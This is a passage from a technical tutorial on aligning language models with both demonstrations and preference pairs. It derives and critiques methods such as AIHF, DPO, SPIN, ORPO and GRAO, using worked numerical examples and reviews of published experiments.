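where E averages over responses y′ that π writes to x. The reward tries to score the demonstration above the policy's responses. The policy tries to close the gap by writing responses that score well, and pays the KL penalty for leaving π0.

The closed form shows why this is the same problem. The policy's best value of E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0) is β log Z(x), so the inner minimum is r(x, y) − β log Z(x), which equals

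β log( πᵣ(y|x) / π0(y|x) ).

This is β times the demonstration's log-likelihood, up to a constant that does not depend on r. Zeng and colleagues describe the minimax problem as an approximation that improves as demonstrations accumulate. The approximation is in how well a finite dataset represents the demonstrators. On a given dataset, the two forms agree exactly if the policy can be any distribution.

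The minimax form is also why the reward gradient has no Hessian term. When the policy minimizes the objective, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the objective, so the reward gradient can treat the policy as fixed.

Away from the minimum, the quantity exceeds its true value by exactly β KL(π ‖ πᵣ). Suppose the policy in the example is still π0 but the rewards are already (0, 1, 2). The average reward under π0 is 0.5, so for a demonstration of C the quantity is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The true value is log(0.343/0.1) = 1.23, and the difference of 0.27 is the KL divergence from π0 to πᵣ. A reward update can therefore increase the quantity by moving πᵣ further from the current policy, without fitting the demonstrations any better.

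### The unbounded reward gap

If the policy is held fixed, the reward gap r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)] has no maximum, because scaling up the rewards scales up the gap. Multiplying the rewards in the example by ten raises the gap from 1.5 to 15. The full minimax objective, however, is bounded because the policy changes with the rewards. Under rewards of (0, 10, 20), the optimal policy produces C almost every time, and the objective is about 2.30, which is log(1/0.1). It can't go higher, since no probability exceeds 1.

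The gap is thus unbounded only if the developer maximises it completely before updating the policy again. The tutorial writes the loop in that way, with a full reward fit in each round, so it needs a different loss. It passes the gap through a log-sigmoid,

log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

which cannot rise above zero. Li and colleagues keep the linear gap in their algorithm and take one small step per round. Zeng, Liu and colleagues also derive their demonstration-only method from the linear form, although the tutorial's runs of it used the log-sigmoid.

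### What the log-sigmoid changes

The log-sigmoid turns each demonstration into an artificial preference pair in which the demonstration beats a policy response. To find the reward that this loss favours, suppose the policy is fixed at π and the demonstrators write response i with probability π_E(i). Among the artificial pairs that contain responses i and j, the share in which i is the demonstration is

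π_E(i) π(j) / ( π_E(i) π(j) + π_E(j) π(i) ).

The Bradley–Terry model reproduces this share exactly when r(x, y) = log( π_E(y|x) / π(y|x) ), plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. The demonstration likelihood instead leads to β log( π_E(y|x) / π0(y|x) ). The log-sigmoid reward has the current policy π in place of the reference model π0, and it lacks the factor β.

In the first round the policy is usually the reference model, so the two rewards agree at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the log-sigmoid reward is ten times too large. For example, suppose the demonstrators write A, B and C 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, with the same π0. Exact reinforcement learning on the log-sigmoid reward would then make the policy write C 99.99% of the time rather than 30%. One benefit of the larger scale is that it matches the printed preference term, which also omits β.

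The second round fails even at β = 1, because the policy now equals π_E. Demonstrations and samples are then indistinguishable, so the best reward is constant and reinforcement learning returns the policy to π0. If a developer refitted the reward completely in every round, the policy would switch between π0 and π_E indefinitely. At β below 1, the swings would grow.

Small reward steps avoid the cycle, but they settle in the wrong place. The reward is then stationary when it equals log(π_E/π) for the very policy that it produces, and solving for that policy gives

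π ∝ π0^(β/(1+β)) · π_E^(1/(1+β)).

At β = 1 this is the geometric mean of the reference and the demonstrators' distribution, rescaled to sum to one. In the example, it is (0.509, 0.311, 0.180), so the policy writes C 18% of the time, whereas maximizing the likelihood would bring it to the demonstrators' 30%. At β = 0.1 the error is much smaller, and the policy writes C 27.5% of the time. Replacing the reference with the latest policy after every round would remove the error at β = 1, but the KL penalty would then no longer tie the policy to a fixed model.

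These results hold for tables of rewards fitted to unlimited data. A reward network that trains briefly in each round makes only part of the change, which is probably why the tutorial's demonstration-only method still improved in its second round. Still, the log-sigmoid loss is not a demonstration's log-probability, because it compares the demonstration with one sampled response instead of every possible response. The ratio of dataset sizes therefore no longer justifies a particular value of w1. The tutorial gives each term its own weight and leaves both for the developer to tune.

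Replacing the linear gap with its log-sigmoid makes training more stable. With a linear gap, the gradient stays just as large when the demonstration already scores far above the policy's response. The log-sigmoid multiplies that gradient by 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when the demonstration scores 5 higher.

### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that the version of the loop with the linear gap converges. Let K be the number of reward updates, and let the step size be proportional to 1/√K. Averaged over the run, two quantities then shrink at the rate K^(−1/2):

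- the largest difference, over all tokens in all contexts, between the log-probabilities of the current policy and of the optimal policy for the current reward;
- the squared length of the gradient of the joint objective.

The second quantity is the square of the gradient's size, so the gradient shrinks only as K^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many updates. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is the best fit when the reward is a table, because the objective is then concave, but with a neural network it may be a local maximum or a saddle point.

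The proof compares how fast the policy approaches its target with how fast the reward updates move that target. Each policy step multiplies the policy's distance from its target by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, and each reward step moves the target by at most a constant times the step size. The distance therefore levels off at about that movement divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, that is up to ten reward steps' worth of movement. Smaller reward steps reduce this distance, so the step size has to fall as K grows.

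Several assumptions of the theorem do not hold for text generation:

The theorem assumes ergodicity, meaning that under any policy the process can get from every state to every other and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. Text generation doesn't satisfy this. A state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so each token leads to a longer text, and the process never revisits a state and stops at the end of the response. Starting a new prompt after each response would formally restore ergodicity, but there is a simpler fix. The proof uses ergodicity to show that a small change in the reward causes a small change in the policy's output distribution, and this follows directly from the softmax formula. If no response's reward changes by more than ε, the probability of any event under πᵣ changes by at most ε/(2β). The gap in the proof is therefore probably harmless.

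The constants in the proof contain 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This term is infinite when γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, which counts later tokens as much as earlier ones. Because responses have a maximum length, a bound based on that length could replace the term.

The proof uses an exact policy step, in which a formula sets the new probability of every token in every context from the exact values of all continuations. PPO on a neural network estimates those values from samples and can stop well short of the optimum. The proof also sets β to 1. With a smaller β, the same change in the reward changes the target policy more.

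The reward must be smooth, meaning its gradient stays below a fixed size and changes gradually with the parameters. Ordinary networks satisfy this only if their weights stay bounded.

Even if every assumption held, the bound would have no practical use, because one of its constants is the square root of the number of contexts times the number of tokens. Zeng and colleagues give Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens. For texts of 512 tokens, the constant is then about 10^1307, and the bound would be uninformative until K passed 10^2600. The theorem is better read as support for the design rule that the reward should change slowly compared with the policy. Li and colleagues followed this rule in their experiments with simulated robots, training the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous movements. Each round had 5,000 policy steps, and the policy's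 learning rate was thirty times that of the reward model.

### The implementation with seven billion parameters

Li and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that joint training may need much more computation than the staged pipeline. They could not run the loop with PPO on their largest models. They used eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each and divided the networks' training state among them with DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3. Even so, they trained with one example per GPU at a time and a maximum length of 512 tokens.

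PPO needs memory for a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. AIHF also trains the reward model, so three of the four networks are in training. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of each network take 14 GB. Training a network adds at least 42 GB for its gradients and the AdamW optimiser's two running averages. Together, the four networks take about 180 GB of the 320 GB available, before any memory for intermediate results or text generation. A developer could move the idle reward model off the GPUs during the policy step, but this would take extra time.

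For the policy step, Li and colleagues substitute an online form of DPO, which needs no critic. In each round, they generate several responses to each prompt from the current policy, score them with the current reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They then run DPO on these pairs.

The substitution also changes the problem, because the pairs record only the order of the scores. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) give identical pairs and therefore identical policy updates. Under the KL-regularised objective with β = 1, however, the optimal policy produces C 34% of the time with the first rewards and about 10% of the time with the second. The policy step discards the size of the reward gaps, which the demonstration term estimates.

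DPO on these pairs also has no finite optimum for a tabular policy, because the higher-scoring response always wins. Each step widens the log-probability gap between winner and loser, though by less as the gap grows. How far the policy moves from π0 therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Selecting the highest of several noisy scores adds another risk, since it often picks a response that the reward model overrates. The samples in the reward update thus come from a policy that may not be close to πᵣ, so the theorem does not cover this implementation.

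The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which keeps the original objective but takes less compute. RLOO draws several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. It uses the actual scores and needs no critic. Li and colleagues mention a similar method, which subtracts a baseline reward, as an alternative to PPO.

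The tutorial also describes the training of the AIHF reward model tested on RewardBench. The base model generated the rejected response for each demonstration, and the reward model was trained on these pairs together with the UltraFeedback pairs. The reward model therefore came from a single round, with no alternation between reward and policy, so its scores, which Li and colleagues also report, don't show whether repeated rounds help.

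### How the loop fails and what the logs show

**The policy lags behind the reward.** The softmax formula can be used to test for this. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in log(π/π0) should equal the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reward gap between C and B is 1 at β = 1, and the policy is (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). The difference in log(π/π0) is 0.44, so the policy has made less than half of the required move. A developer can log the ratio of the actual difference to the required one over many sampled pairs. If the ratio is well below 1, the policy needs more training per round or the reward step should be smaller. If it is above 1, the policy has moved further than the reward justifies, which best-against-worst DPO can easily cause.

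**Reward gaps keep growing.** One cause is a policy that lags behind the reward. If the policy stays at π0 while the demonstrators write A, B and C with shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average linear gradient is (−0.2, 0, 0.2) at every step. With a step size of 0.1, the gap between C and A grows by 0.04 per step, passing its correct value of 1.50 after 38 steps and reaching 4 after 100. In the logs, the average reward of demonstrations minus that of policy samples climbs in a straight line. In a healthy run on demonstrations alone, this difference rises at first, then falls back towards zero as the policy learns to match the demonstrators. With preference pairs included, it should still settle, though perhaps at another value. The second cause is data with no finite best reward, such as a single demonstration per prompt. The policy then keeps up with the reward, and the warning sign is that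 the demonstrations used in training become ever more probable while new ones do not.

A reward model can often separate demonstrations from policy samples by surface features, such as formatting, length or a missing ending where the sample hit the token limit. Its accuracy at this then rises close to 100% within a few updates and stays there. With the log-sigmoid loss, the demonstration loss drops almost to zero, and the demonstrations stop contributing to training. With the linear gap loss, the reward for those features keeps growing, and the policy's responses drift towards them, for instance by getting longer. Accuracy near 50% could mean either that the policy matches the demonstrators or that the reward model has learned nothing. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs distinguishes the two cases.

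**The policy becomes better than the demonstrations.** Both forms of the update raise the reward of human-written text and lower the reward of the policy's text, even when the policy's text is better. Zeng and colleagues note that treating demonstrations as winners is reasonable if the demonstrations are high quality. The Reddit summaries would fail that condition late in training, since raters liked them less than a trained model's output. The reward gap would look normal, but accuracy on held-out preference pairs would fall from one round to the next, and raters would prefer policy samples to demonstrations more than half the time. At that point, the developer should lower w1 or stop adding rounds.

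## Training the policy directly on both datasets

The alternating loop needs a separate reward model, and it needs samples from the policy because nobody can compute the normaliser Z(x). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), avoids both requirements by writing the reward in terms of the policy and training only the policy. Li and colleagues add a demonstration term to DPO and call the result Direct AIHF.

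### From reward differences to DPO

The closed form of the optimal policy, solved for the reward, is r(x, y) = β log( πᵣ(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The normaliser depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log( πᵣ(y⁺|x) / π0(y⁺|x) ) − β log( πᵣ(y⁻|x) / π0(y⁻|x) ).

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and replaces πᵣ with the language model π that the developer is training. It maximises the average over preference pairs of

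log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π0(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π0(y⁻|x) ) ).

Training starts at π = π0, where both log-ratios are zero and the model predicts an even split for every pair. Each step then raises log π(y⁺) and lowers log π(y⁻) in proportion to β(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that y⁺ wins. A predicted chance of 73% requires a gap of 1/β between the two log-ratios, or 10 at β = 0.1. For two 200-token responses, raising the winner's average log-probability per token by 0.025 and lowering the loser's by the same amount produces this gap.

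### Direct AIHF

Direct AIHF maximises

w1 · (average of log π(y|x) over demonstrations) + (average of the DPO expression over preference pairs).

The demonstration part is the ordinary SFT objective. In each step, the developer computes the log-probabilities of a batch of demonstrations under π, and of a batch of preferred and rejected responses under both π and π0. Training uses no reward model, critic or text generation. At seven billion parameters, the trained policy and the frozen reference take about 70 GB, compared with 180 GB for the four networks of the PPO version, counted the same way.

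Li and colleagues' equation for this objective contains an error. It swaps the reference probabilities, dividing the policy's probability of the preferred response by the reference probability of the rejected one, and vice versa. Zeng and colleagues print the correct version. The swap changes the sign of the reference term, so a policy that fits the printed equation is proportional to exp(r/β)/π0 instead of π0 · exp(r/β). In the three-response example, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the printed equation gives the policy (0.020, 0.107, 0.873) instead of (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). It favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model, which for a language model would mostly be nonsense. Li and colleagues report good scores for Direct AIHF, so their code presumably has the correct subscripts.

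### Why the optimal-policy constraint excludes nothing

Li and colleagues obtain Direct AIHF by dropping the two-level problem's requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. Zeng and colleagues describe DPO in the same way and conclude that it has a larger set of solutions than RLHF. But if the reward can be any function and π0 gives every response positive probability, dropping the requirement has no effect.

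To prove this, take any policy π that gives every response positive probability. We have already seen that it is the optimal policy for the reward

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ),

since π0 · exp(r/β) then equals π and Z(x) = 1. In the other direction, each finite reward has exactly one optimal policy, which also gives every response positive probability. Policies and rewards thus match one to one, apart from the constant that we can add to all rewards for a prompt.

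The two objectives also have the same value at each matched pair. Their demonstration terms, log πᵣ(y|x) and log π(y|x), are equal. In the preference term, the reward difference equals the difference between the log-ratios because log Z cancels. Direct AIHF and the joint objective therefore have the same maximum at the same policy. A policy that gives some response zero probability is a limit of policies that give every response positive probability, and corresponds to an infinite reward gap.

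Suppose the data in the example are one demonstration of C and one pair in which C beat B, with w1 = 1. The joint objective computed from the rewards (0, 1, 2) is log 0.343 + log σ(1) = −1.07 − 0.31 = −1.38. Computing it from the policy (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) alone gives the same value, because the log-ratios of B and C are 0.23 and 1.23, which also differ by 1.

Minimizing the sum of an SFT loss and a DPO loss therefore maximizes the joint log-likelihood, provided that w1 is the ratio of demonstrations to pairs. This objective makes the same modelling assumptions, including a temperature of β for demonstrators and 1 for raters.

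Direct AIHF needs no sampling because it replaces the normaliser Z with the language model's own normalisation. A reward network's scores have no fixed total, so turning them into probabilities requires Z, a sum over all possible responses. A language model normalises over its vocabulary one token at a time, which takes 64 million terms for a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000. The product of the token probabilities is then a proper distribution over responses.

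### When the reference model rules out a response

The proof fails if π0 is zero somewhere, because log(π/π0) is then undefined. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with an example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The example has three responses, and its only data are pairs in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model π0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
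| Policies that maximise the DPO objective | α | 0 | 1 − α |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO objective reaches its upper limit whenever y₂ has probability zero and y₁ does not. The response y₃ appears in no pair, so it can have any probability below 1. (Zeng and colleagues print the range of α as 0 ≤ α < 1. It should be 0 < α ≤ 1, since the objective is undefined when y₁ has probability zero.) Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty cannot produce y₃, because π0 · exp(r/β) is zero at y₃ for every reward. Here the optimal-policy constraint excludes every policy that can produce a response π0 rules out.

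If y₃ has a reference probability of 0.001, the policy that splits its probability evenly between y₁ and y₃ becomes optimal for a reward that scores y₃ above y₁ by 6.2β. The pairs contain no evidence against that reward, so fitting a table of rewards to them leaves the staged pipeline as free as DPO to put probability on y₃. This is the realistic case, because a language model gives every response positive probability unless the developer blocks certain tokens. The probability y₃ receives then depends on how the networks generalise from other text.

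Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should not use DPO when the pairs cover the possible responses poorly. The demonstration term removes part of this problem. If y₁ is also a demonstration, the SFT loss is lowest at α = 1, and this is the only solution for any positive w1. If y₃ is the demonstration and π0(y₃) is zero, the demonstration has a log-likelihood of minus infinity under every reward in the two-level problem, whereas Direct AIHF raises π(y₃).

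### What still separates direct and alternating training

**The class of rewards.** A separate reward network may not be able to represent every function, and its limits determine how it scores responses that raters never compared. Suppose raters compare only A with B and choose B 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. If the reward must be a weight times a politeness score, and A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, then C's reward is 2, and at β = 1 the optimal policy writes C 34% of the time. DPO with a separate adjustable score for each response changes only the scores of A and B. Starting from π0, it ends at (0.380, 0.516, 0.104), so C stays close to its original 10%. The politeness reward gives the better policy only if raters preferred B for its politeness.

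Direct training can only learn rewards of the form β log(π/π0), where π is a policy that the network can represent, so the limits of the policy network also restrict the reward. A policy network and a separate reward network can generalise very differently from the same pairs. Li and colleagues tested both on RewardBench, where the log-ratio of a DPO-trained policy averaged 51.2% and a reward network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss averaged 71.2%. The objective is the same for both, so the difference must come from the network and its training.

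Direct AIHF trains only on text in the two datasets. At each position in a demonstration, raising the probability of the next token lowers that of every alternative, but the model never trains on the text that would follow those alternatives. It therefore doesn't learn to continue after its own mistakes. Alternating training samples from the model and so does train on such text, though this helps only where the reward model scores it reliably. Zeng and colleagues cite one comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's output 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with 28% ties. The comparison used preference pairs without a joint demonstration term, so it is evidence about sampling versus direct training, not about whether to combine the datasets.

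Direct training and learning an explicit reward have the same optimum, but they take different routes to it, and developers stop both early. Direct training has a fixed loss, so the policy cannot lag behind a changing reward. But the DPO loss depends only on how π(y⁺) compares with π(y⁻), so a step can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to text that no rater has seen. The SFT term counteracts this by rewarding a high absolute probability for good answers.

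### SPIN and Self-Play AIHF

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) brought sampling back into direct training with SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Recall that SPIN pairs each demonstration y with a response y′ from the current policy π_t. In round t, the developer trains a new policy π by maximising

log σ( β log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) ).

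This is DPO with π_t as the reference model. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a two-player game. One player learns a score that separates demonstrations from the policy's responses, and the other moves the policy towards high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_t. Writing the score as β log(π/π_t) combines the two players' updates into one training step.

SPIN has no fixed reference because it updates the reference in every round. If the scores are stored in a table and data is unlimited, the best score in round t is log(π_E/π_t), where π_E is the demonstrators' distribution and π_t is the current policy. The new policy is then proportional to π_t · (π_E/π_t)^(1/β). Each round therefore multiplies the difference between log π_t and log π_E by 1 − 1/β, up to a constant. At β = 1 the policy matches the demonstrators after one round and stays there. At β = 0.5 it overshoots by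 as much as it was off before, so it oscillates indefinitely. Below 0.5 the oscillations grow. A network that trains briefly moves only part of the way to the new policy, so a small β can still work in practice. Overshooting is still one possible explanation for SPIN's drop from 6.16 to 3.29 on MT-Bench in its second round.

Self-Play AIHF adds the DPO term for real preference pairs to a SPIN-like term with weight w1. The objective printed by Li and colleagues uses the fixed π0 as the reference in both terms. For their seven-billion-parameter model, they selected 50,000 demonstrations and generated new responses from the current model in each epoch. Zeng and colleagues equate this objective with an existing method, SPAC (self-play with adversarial critic), although they list SPAC among the preference-only methods in describing their experiments.

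The self-play term is the log-sigmoid loss from alternating training with the reward written as β log(π/π0), not the log-likelihood of a demonstration. On demonstrations alone, it therefore settles at the same compromise, π0^(β/(1+β)) · π_E^(1/(1+β)), instead of at π_E. The error is small when π0 has already gone through SFT on the same demonstrations, because π0 and π_E are then close. Still, Direct AIHF uses the exact demonstration likelihood without the samples that Self-Play AIHF needs for its approximation.

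### The SFT loss as a guard against overrated answers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same sum of losses from a different starting point in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Their concern was that a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. They therefore looked for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the pairs reasonably well. Up to notation, the problem is

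max over π, min over r: E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0) − E_base[r] + (1/η) · (preference loss of r),

where E_base averages over responses from a baseline distribution and η > 0 controls how strictly the reward must fit the pairs. The reward can hurt the policy only by scoring its responses low relative to the baseline.

With an unrestricted reward, we can swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The first three terms are then the minimax objective from alternating training with its sign reversed, and with a baseline response y in place of the demonstration. At the best policy for a fixed reward, their value is

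−β log( πᵣ(y|x) / π0(y|x) ),

which is β times the SFT loss on y, plus a constant. Multiplying everything by η gives the DPO loss plus ηβ times the SFT loss. This is Direct AIHF with w1 = ηβ.

The shared-reward interpretation also applies to this method if the baseline responses are demonstrations from the same population. If the developer instead uses the preferred responses from the pairs as the baseline, each rater's choice counts twice, once as a preference over one alternative and once as a choice from all possible responses, even though the rater compared only two. The SFT term still restrains the policy in that case, but it no longer provides independent evidence about the reward.

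### ORPO and a uniform reference

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) removed the reference model altogether in *ORPO*. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, applies an SFT loss to the preferred response and adds a weighted preference term,

log σ( log odds(y⁺|x) − log odds(y⁻|x) ), where odds(y|x) = π(y|x) / (1 − π(y|x)).

If π(y|x) is the probability of a whole response, it is so small that 1 − π is practically 1, and the log-odds practically equal log π. ORPO is then nearly the same as the joint objective with a uniform reference, β = 1 and r = log π. With these settings, the joint objective is also the combination of demonstrations with the pair model in *Beyond RLHF*, at γ = 1. A uniform reference alone would allow nonsense, but the SFT term keeps the policy near fluent text.

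The approximation fails if the developer computes the odds from the average probability per token to keep the numbers in a manageable range. A response with an average log-probability of −1 per token then has log-odds of −0.54, and one at −2 has log-odds of −1.85. This gap of 1.3 doesn't depend on length, whereas the log-probabilities of two whole 200-token responses with these averages would differ by 200. ORPO's SFT term also uses the winners of the pairs, so it has the same double-counting problem as Liu, Lu and colleagues' method.

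### A later method with an outside reward

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, combine imitation with reinforcement learning in a single loss that they call GRAO (group relative alignment optimisation). For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares each one with a reference answer and returns 1 if it is better, 0 for a tie and −1 if it is worse. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns each reward into an advantage A. Write ℓ for the average log-probability per token. The objective is then the average over the eight responses oᵢ of

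Aᵢ · ℓ(oᵢ) + 0.5 · A_y · ℓ(y) + 0.6 · Aᵢ · ( ℓ(oᵢ) − ℓ(y) ),

where y is the reference answer and A_y its advantage. Wang and colleagues call the parts exploration, imitation and alignment regularisation.

With the mean as defined in the paper, the eight advantages add up to zero, so ℓ(y) drops out of the regulariser. This leaves 1.6 times the exploration part plus the imitation part.

The imitation part is an SFT loss whose weight changes from prompt to prompt. The reference answer ties with itself and gets a reward of 0. If six of the eight responses are worse than the reference answer, one ties and one is better, A_y is 0.90 and the SFT loss has a weight of 0.45. If six are better and two are worse, the weight is −0.29, and training pushes the policy away from the reference answer. This has the same effect as automatically lowering w1 when the policy overtakes its demonstrations, except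 that maximizing the likelihood never pushes the policy away from a demonstration, as a negative weight does.

In their ablation on the helpfulness data, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the full loss scored 67.98 for gain over the starting model. Removing the imitation part lowered this to 63.79, and removing the regulariser lowered it to 61.18. If the code follows the printed formula, the regulariser only changes the balance between the other two parts, so the larger drop from removing it would mean the result is sensitive to this balance. DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the training reward and the final scores.

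GRAO's reward reflects DeepSeek-V3's judgement and is not inferred from the data. The prompts come with rejected answers, but the loss does not use them. The table compares GRAO with the other methods.

| Method | Use of demonstrations | Use of preference pairs | Reference model | Does one inferred reward explain both losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | DPO loss | Fixed π0 | Only pairs are involved |
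| Direct AIHF | SFT loss | DPO loss | Fixed π0 | Yes |
| Liu, Lu and colleagues | SFT loss on baseline responses | DPO loss | Fixed π0 | Yes, if the baseline responses are demonstrations |
| SPIN | DPO loss against the policy's own responses | None | Previous policy | Only demonstrations are involved |
| Self-Play AIHF | DPO loss against the policy's own responses | DPO loss | Fixed π0 | Partly, since the demonstration loss is not a likelihood |
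| ORPO | SFT loss on preferred responses | Log-odds loss | None | Approximately, with whole-response probabilities |
| GRAO | SFT loss with a varying weight | None | None | No |

### The weight on the demonstrations

Under the likelihood interpretation of Direct AIHF, w1 must equal the ratio of demonstrations to pairs, which is 3.4 for Li and colleagues' data. They tried three much smaller values with their seven-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average score over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the scores on two individual tests: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second column is w1 times the number of pairs, which is the number of fully counted demonstrations that would have the same influence.

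| w1 | Equivalent number of demonstrations | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 611 | 63.46 | 57.55 | 36.61 |
| 0.001 | 61 | 63.80 | 58.73 | 36.84 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 64.28 | 60.03 | 39.80 |
| 0 (DPO) | 0 | 63.19 | 53.17 | 39.20 |

At the best of these weights, about 208,000 demonstrations count for as much as six. The objective is effectively DPO with a slight pull towards the demonstrations. The interpretation by Liu, Lu and colleagues describes this better than the idea of fitting one reward to the combined evidence, because their weight ηβ is a setting to tune, unrelated to the sizes of the datasets.

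The weight alone doesn't easily explain the scores either. They rise as w1 falls, yet DPO, the limit at w1 = 0, scores lower than all three. Going from 0.0001 to 0 hardly changes the objective but lowers the score by 1.1 points, and the difference on TruthfulQA accounts for all of the drop. A tiny weight can matter where the pairs give no information, as in the example with y₃, but its pull there is equally tiny and would need very long training to take effect. More likely, the DPO run differed in some other way, or much of the difference is noise. The table has no error bars. Li and colleagues call the improvement over the baselines robust to the choice of w1, but the three weights are all close to zero, so the results support this only in that range.

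A weight below 3.4 makes sense because the reference model had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, the source of the demonstrations, so a large weight counts them twice. In the earlier two-response calculation, with a perfect SFT reference, a true reward gap of 1 and β = 1, DPO alone writes the better response 88% of the time. Adding the demonstrations at w1 = 3.4 lowers this to 78%, close to the SFT model's 73%, while adding them at w1 = 0.01 leaves it at 88%. At 0.01, however, the demonstrations contribute almost nothing beyond their effect on the reference.

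The temperature β also affects the balance. The DPO loss has a gradient of at most β in magnitude with respect to log π(y⁺), and β/2 at the start of training. At β = 0.1, a common choice, the starting value is 0.05, so an SFT weight of 3.4 would make the SFT gradient 68 times as strong for responses with gradients of similar size. The preference pairs then have very little effect, and a small w1 partly restores the balance.

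The meaning of w1 also depends on whether the code sums or averages over tokens. The log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens, and Li and colleagues use sums in their formulas. Standard SFT code averages the loss over tokens, while DPO code usually sums log-probabilities over each response. Combining the two without adjustment divides the demonstration term by the average demonstration length. With 200-token demonstrations, a nominal weight of 0.01 becomes 0.00005 on the likelihood scale, and matching the dataset-size ratio of 3.4 would require a nominal weight of 680. Averaging therefore widens the gap between 0.01 and 3.4 and cannot explain it.

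Li and colleagues do not specify whether their code sums or averages the demonstration loss over tokens, but the weights they tried suggest that it sums. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 200-token demonstration has a summed loss of 200, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69. Weighting the demonstration loss by about 0.0035 makes the two losses equal, and this weight is within the range they tested. With averages, the weight would have to be 0.69. Matching the sizes of two losses is a common way to pick a starting weight, but the size of a loss does not measure how much its data reveal about the reward.

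To test the likelihood interpretation, a developer would extend the range of w1 to 3.4 on the summed scale, start from a reference model that has not trained on the demonstrations, and measure how well each policy's log-ratios predict raters' choices on new pairs.

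## Experiments that compare joint and staged training

Li and colleagues compared the joint method with the staged pipeline on simulated robots, film reviews, dialogues with small language models, and a model with seven billion parameters. They knew the true reward for the robots, so they could measure success directly. For the language models, they used a sentiment classifier, another learned reward model or standard benchmarks, so those results are harder to interpret.

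### Simulated robots

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that researchers use to test control methods. Li and colleagues chose three of its standard tasks: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner and a two-legged walker. The policy sets the forces at the joints, and the simulator's own reward depends mainly on how fast the robot moves forward.

The data came from copies of an expert saved while it trained on the simulator's reward. The copies' behaviour was sorted into low, medium and high quality. The high-quality data supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the low- and medium-quality data supplied 20,000 preference pairs. The staged baseline started from a policy that had copied the demonstrations, whereas AIHF started from a random policy. Both methods learned their own rewards and were scored with the simulator's reward. Each curve is the average of three runs.

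Li and colleagues report that AIHF clearly outperformed the staged pipeline. They argue that 10,000 demonstrations were too few to train a good starting policy by copying, so the reward model learned from mediocre behaviour and could not improve the policy much.

This experiment measures success by the true reward, which is a strength because neither method could raise it by exploiting a flaw in a learned judge. AIHF also had the worse starting point, so the starting points don't explain the result. But only the joint reward model sees expert behaviour. The staged reward model sees nothing above medium quality, so it has to extrapolate to recognise an expert.

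A developer could remove much of this difference without joint training by adding pairs in which a demonstration beats the agent's own behaviour, as Ibarz and colleagues did for the Atari games. The plots also don't include a method that learns a reward from demonstrations alone. With expert demonstrations, such a method might do as well as AIHF, which would mean the preference pairs contributed nothing. The case where demonstrations are the weaker source also matters, as the Reddit summaries showed. Testing medium-quality demonstrations with high-quality pairs would show how much the joint method loses in that case.

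### Film reviews and the cost of a higher score

In another test, a language model had to write film reviews with a positive tone. The data came from IMDb, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Positive tone is a single, easily recognised property, so either demonstrations or preference pairs alone should be enough to identify it. The task is a reasonable check that an implementation works, but it provides little evidence about open-ended requests, where a good answer has many properties.

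Li and colleagues also set out to measure how much reward each method gains for a given KL divergence from the starting model. This is a better measure than average reward alone, because a policy can earn more reward just by moving further from the starting model. In the three-response example with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and true rewards (0, 1, 2), a policy trained on the true reward with β = 1 earns 1.06 on average, at a KL divergence of 0.30 from π0. With β = 0.5 and the same reward, it earns 1.59 at a divergence of 1.06.

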